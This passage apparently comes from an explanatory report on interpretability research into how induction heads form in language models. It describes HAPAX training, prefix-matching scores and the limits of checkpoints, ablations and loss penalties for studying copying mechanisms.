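The HAPAX models had no comparable abrupt change. In the smaller ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

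Şahin and colleagues also examined the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the basis of Olsson and colleagues' score. In ordinary training, the benefit of the longer context increased suddenly. With HAPAX, this benefit shrank during training, even though the model learned abstractive tasks. When Şahin and colleagues measured the difference only on tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement. The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to be mostly an improvement in copying. Copying has a large effect on the average loss because repeated bigrams are common in text.

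The timing supports the same conclusion. In two more pairs of runs with different seeds, the benefit of the longer context peaked around step 1,600 in the ordinary models. When the examples excluded the answer, abstractive accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in both kinds of model, then rose at about the same time in both.

These results count against the idea that few-shot learning depends on the abrupt formation of many induction heads. They don't rule out a contribution from a few weak ones, since the HAPAX model kept some ability to copy. A stricter version also ignored pairs of tokens similar to earlier pairs, which excluded over half the text. Copying fell further, and average accuracy on abstractive tasks dropped to 10.9%, or 12.8% when the examples excluded the answer. The lower accuracy could be due to the loss of copying or to the loss of so much other useful training signal.

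### What checkpoints and ablations can miss

Researchers need checkpoints from early in training to study when induction heads form. The first checkpoint of the OLMo language models comes after about 4 billion tokens, by which time the heads have probably already formed. Aoyama and colleagues found no public model family other than Pythia with checkpoints early enough for their purpose. Even closely spaced checkpoints, like loss curves, can show the order of events but not their causes.

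Ablations test what a finished model uses, and the result depends on what the researcher removes. When Şahin and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to copying, they replaced its output only at the last position. Disabling a head at every position would also have disrupted the previous-token heads that induction heads rely on, making previous-token heads look like induction heads.

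A model can also rebuild what an experimenter removes during training. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried resetting every head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters then formed about three times as many strong heads as in ordinary training. They also added a loss penalty for the usual attention pattern. The prefix-matching score fell, but the model still copied, because its heads learned to attend one position away from the usual place and retrieve the information from there. A low score therefore does not prove that a model has no copying mechanism.

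A high prefix-matching score can also arise without training on repeated bigrams. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the second model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of ordinary training. This suggests that which heads become induction heads may depend partly on their random starting weights.

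Changing the loss avoids some of these problems, but each change requires training a new model. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads by changing the weight of selected tokens in the loss, though in a language model with only 3 million parameters. The larger HAPAX model has 2.8 billion parameters, and one training run took about 1,344 GPU-hours.
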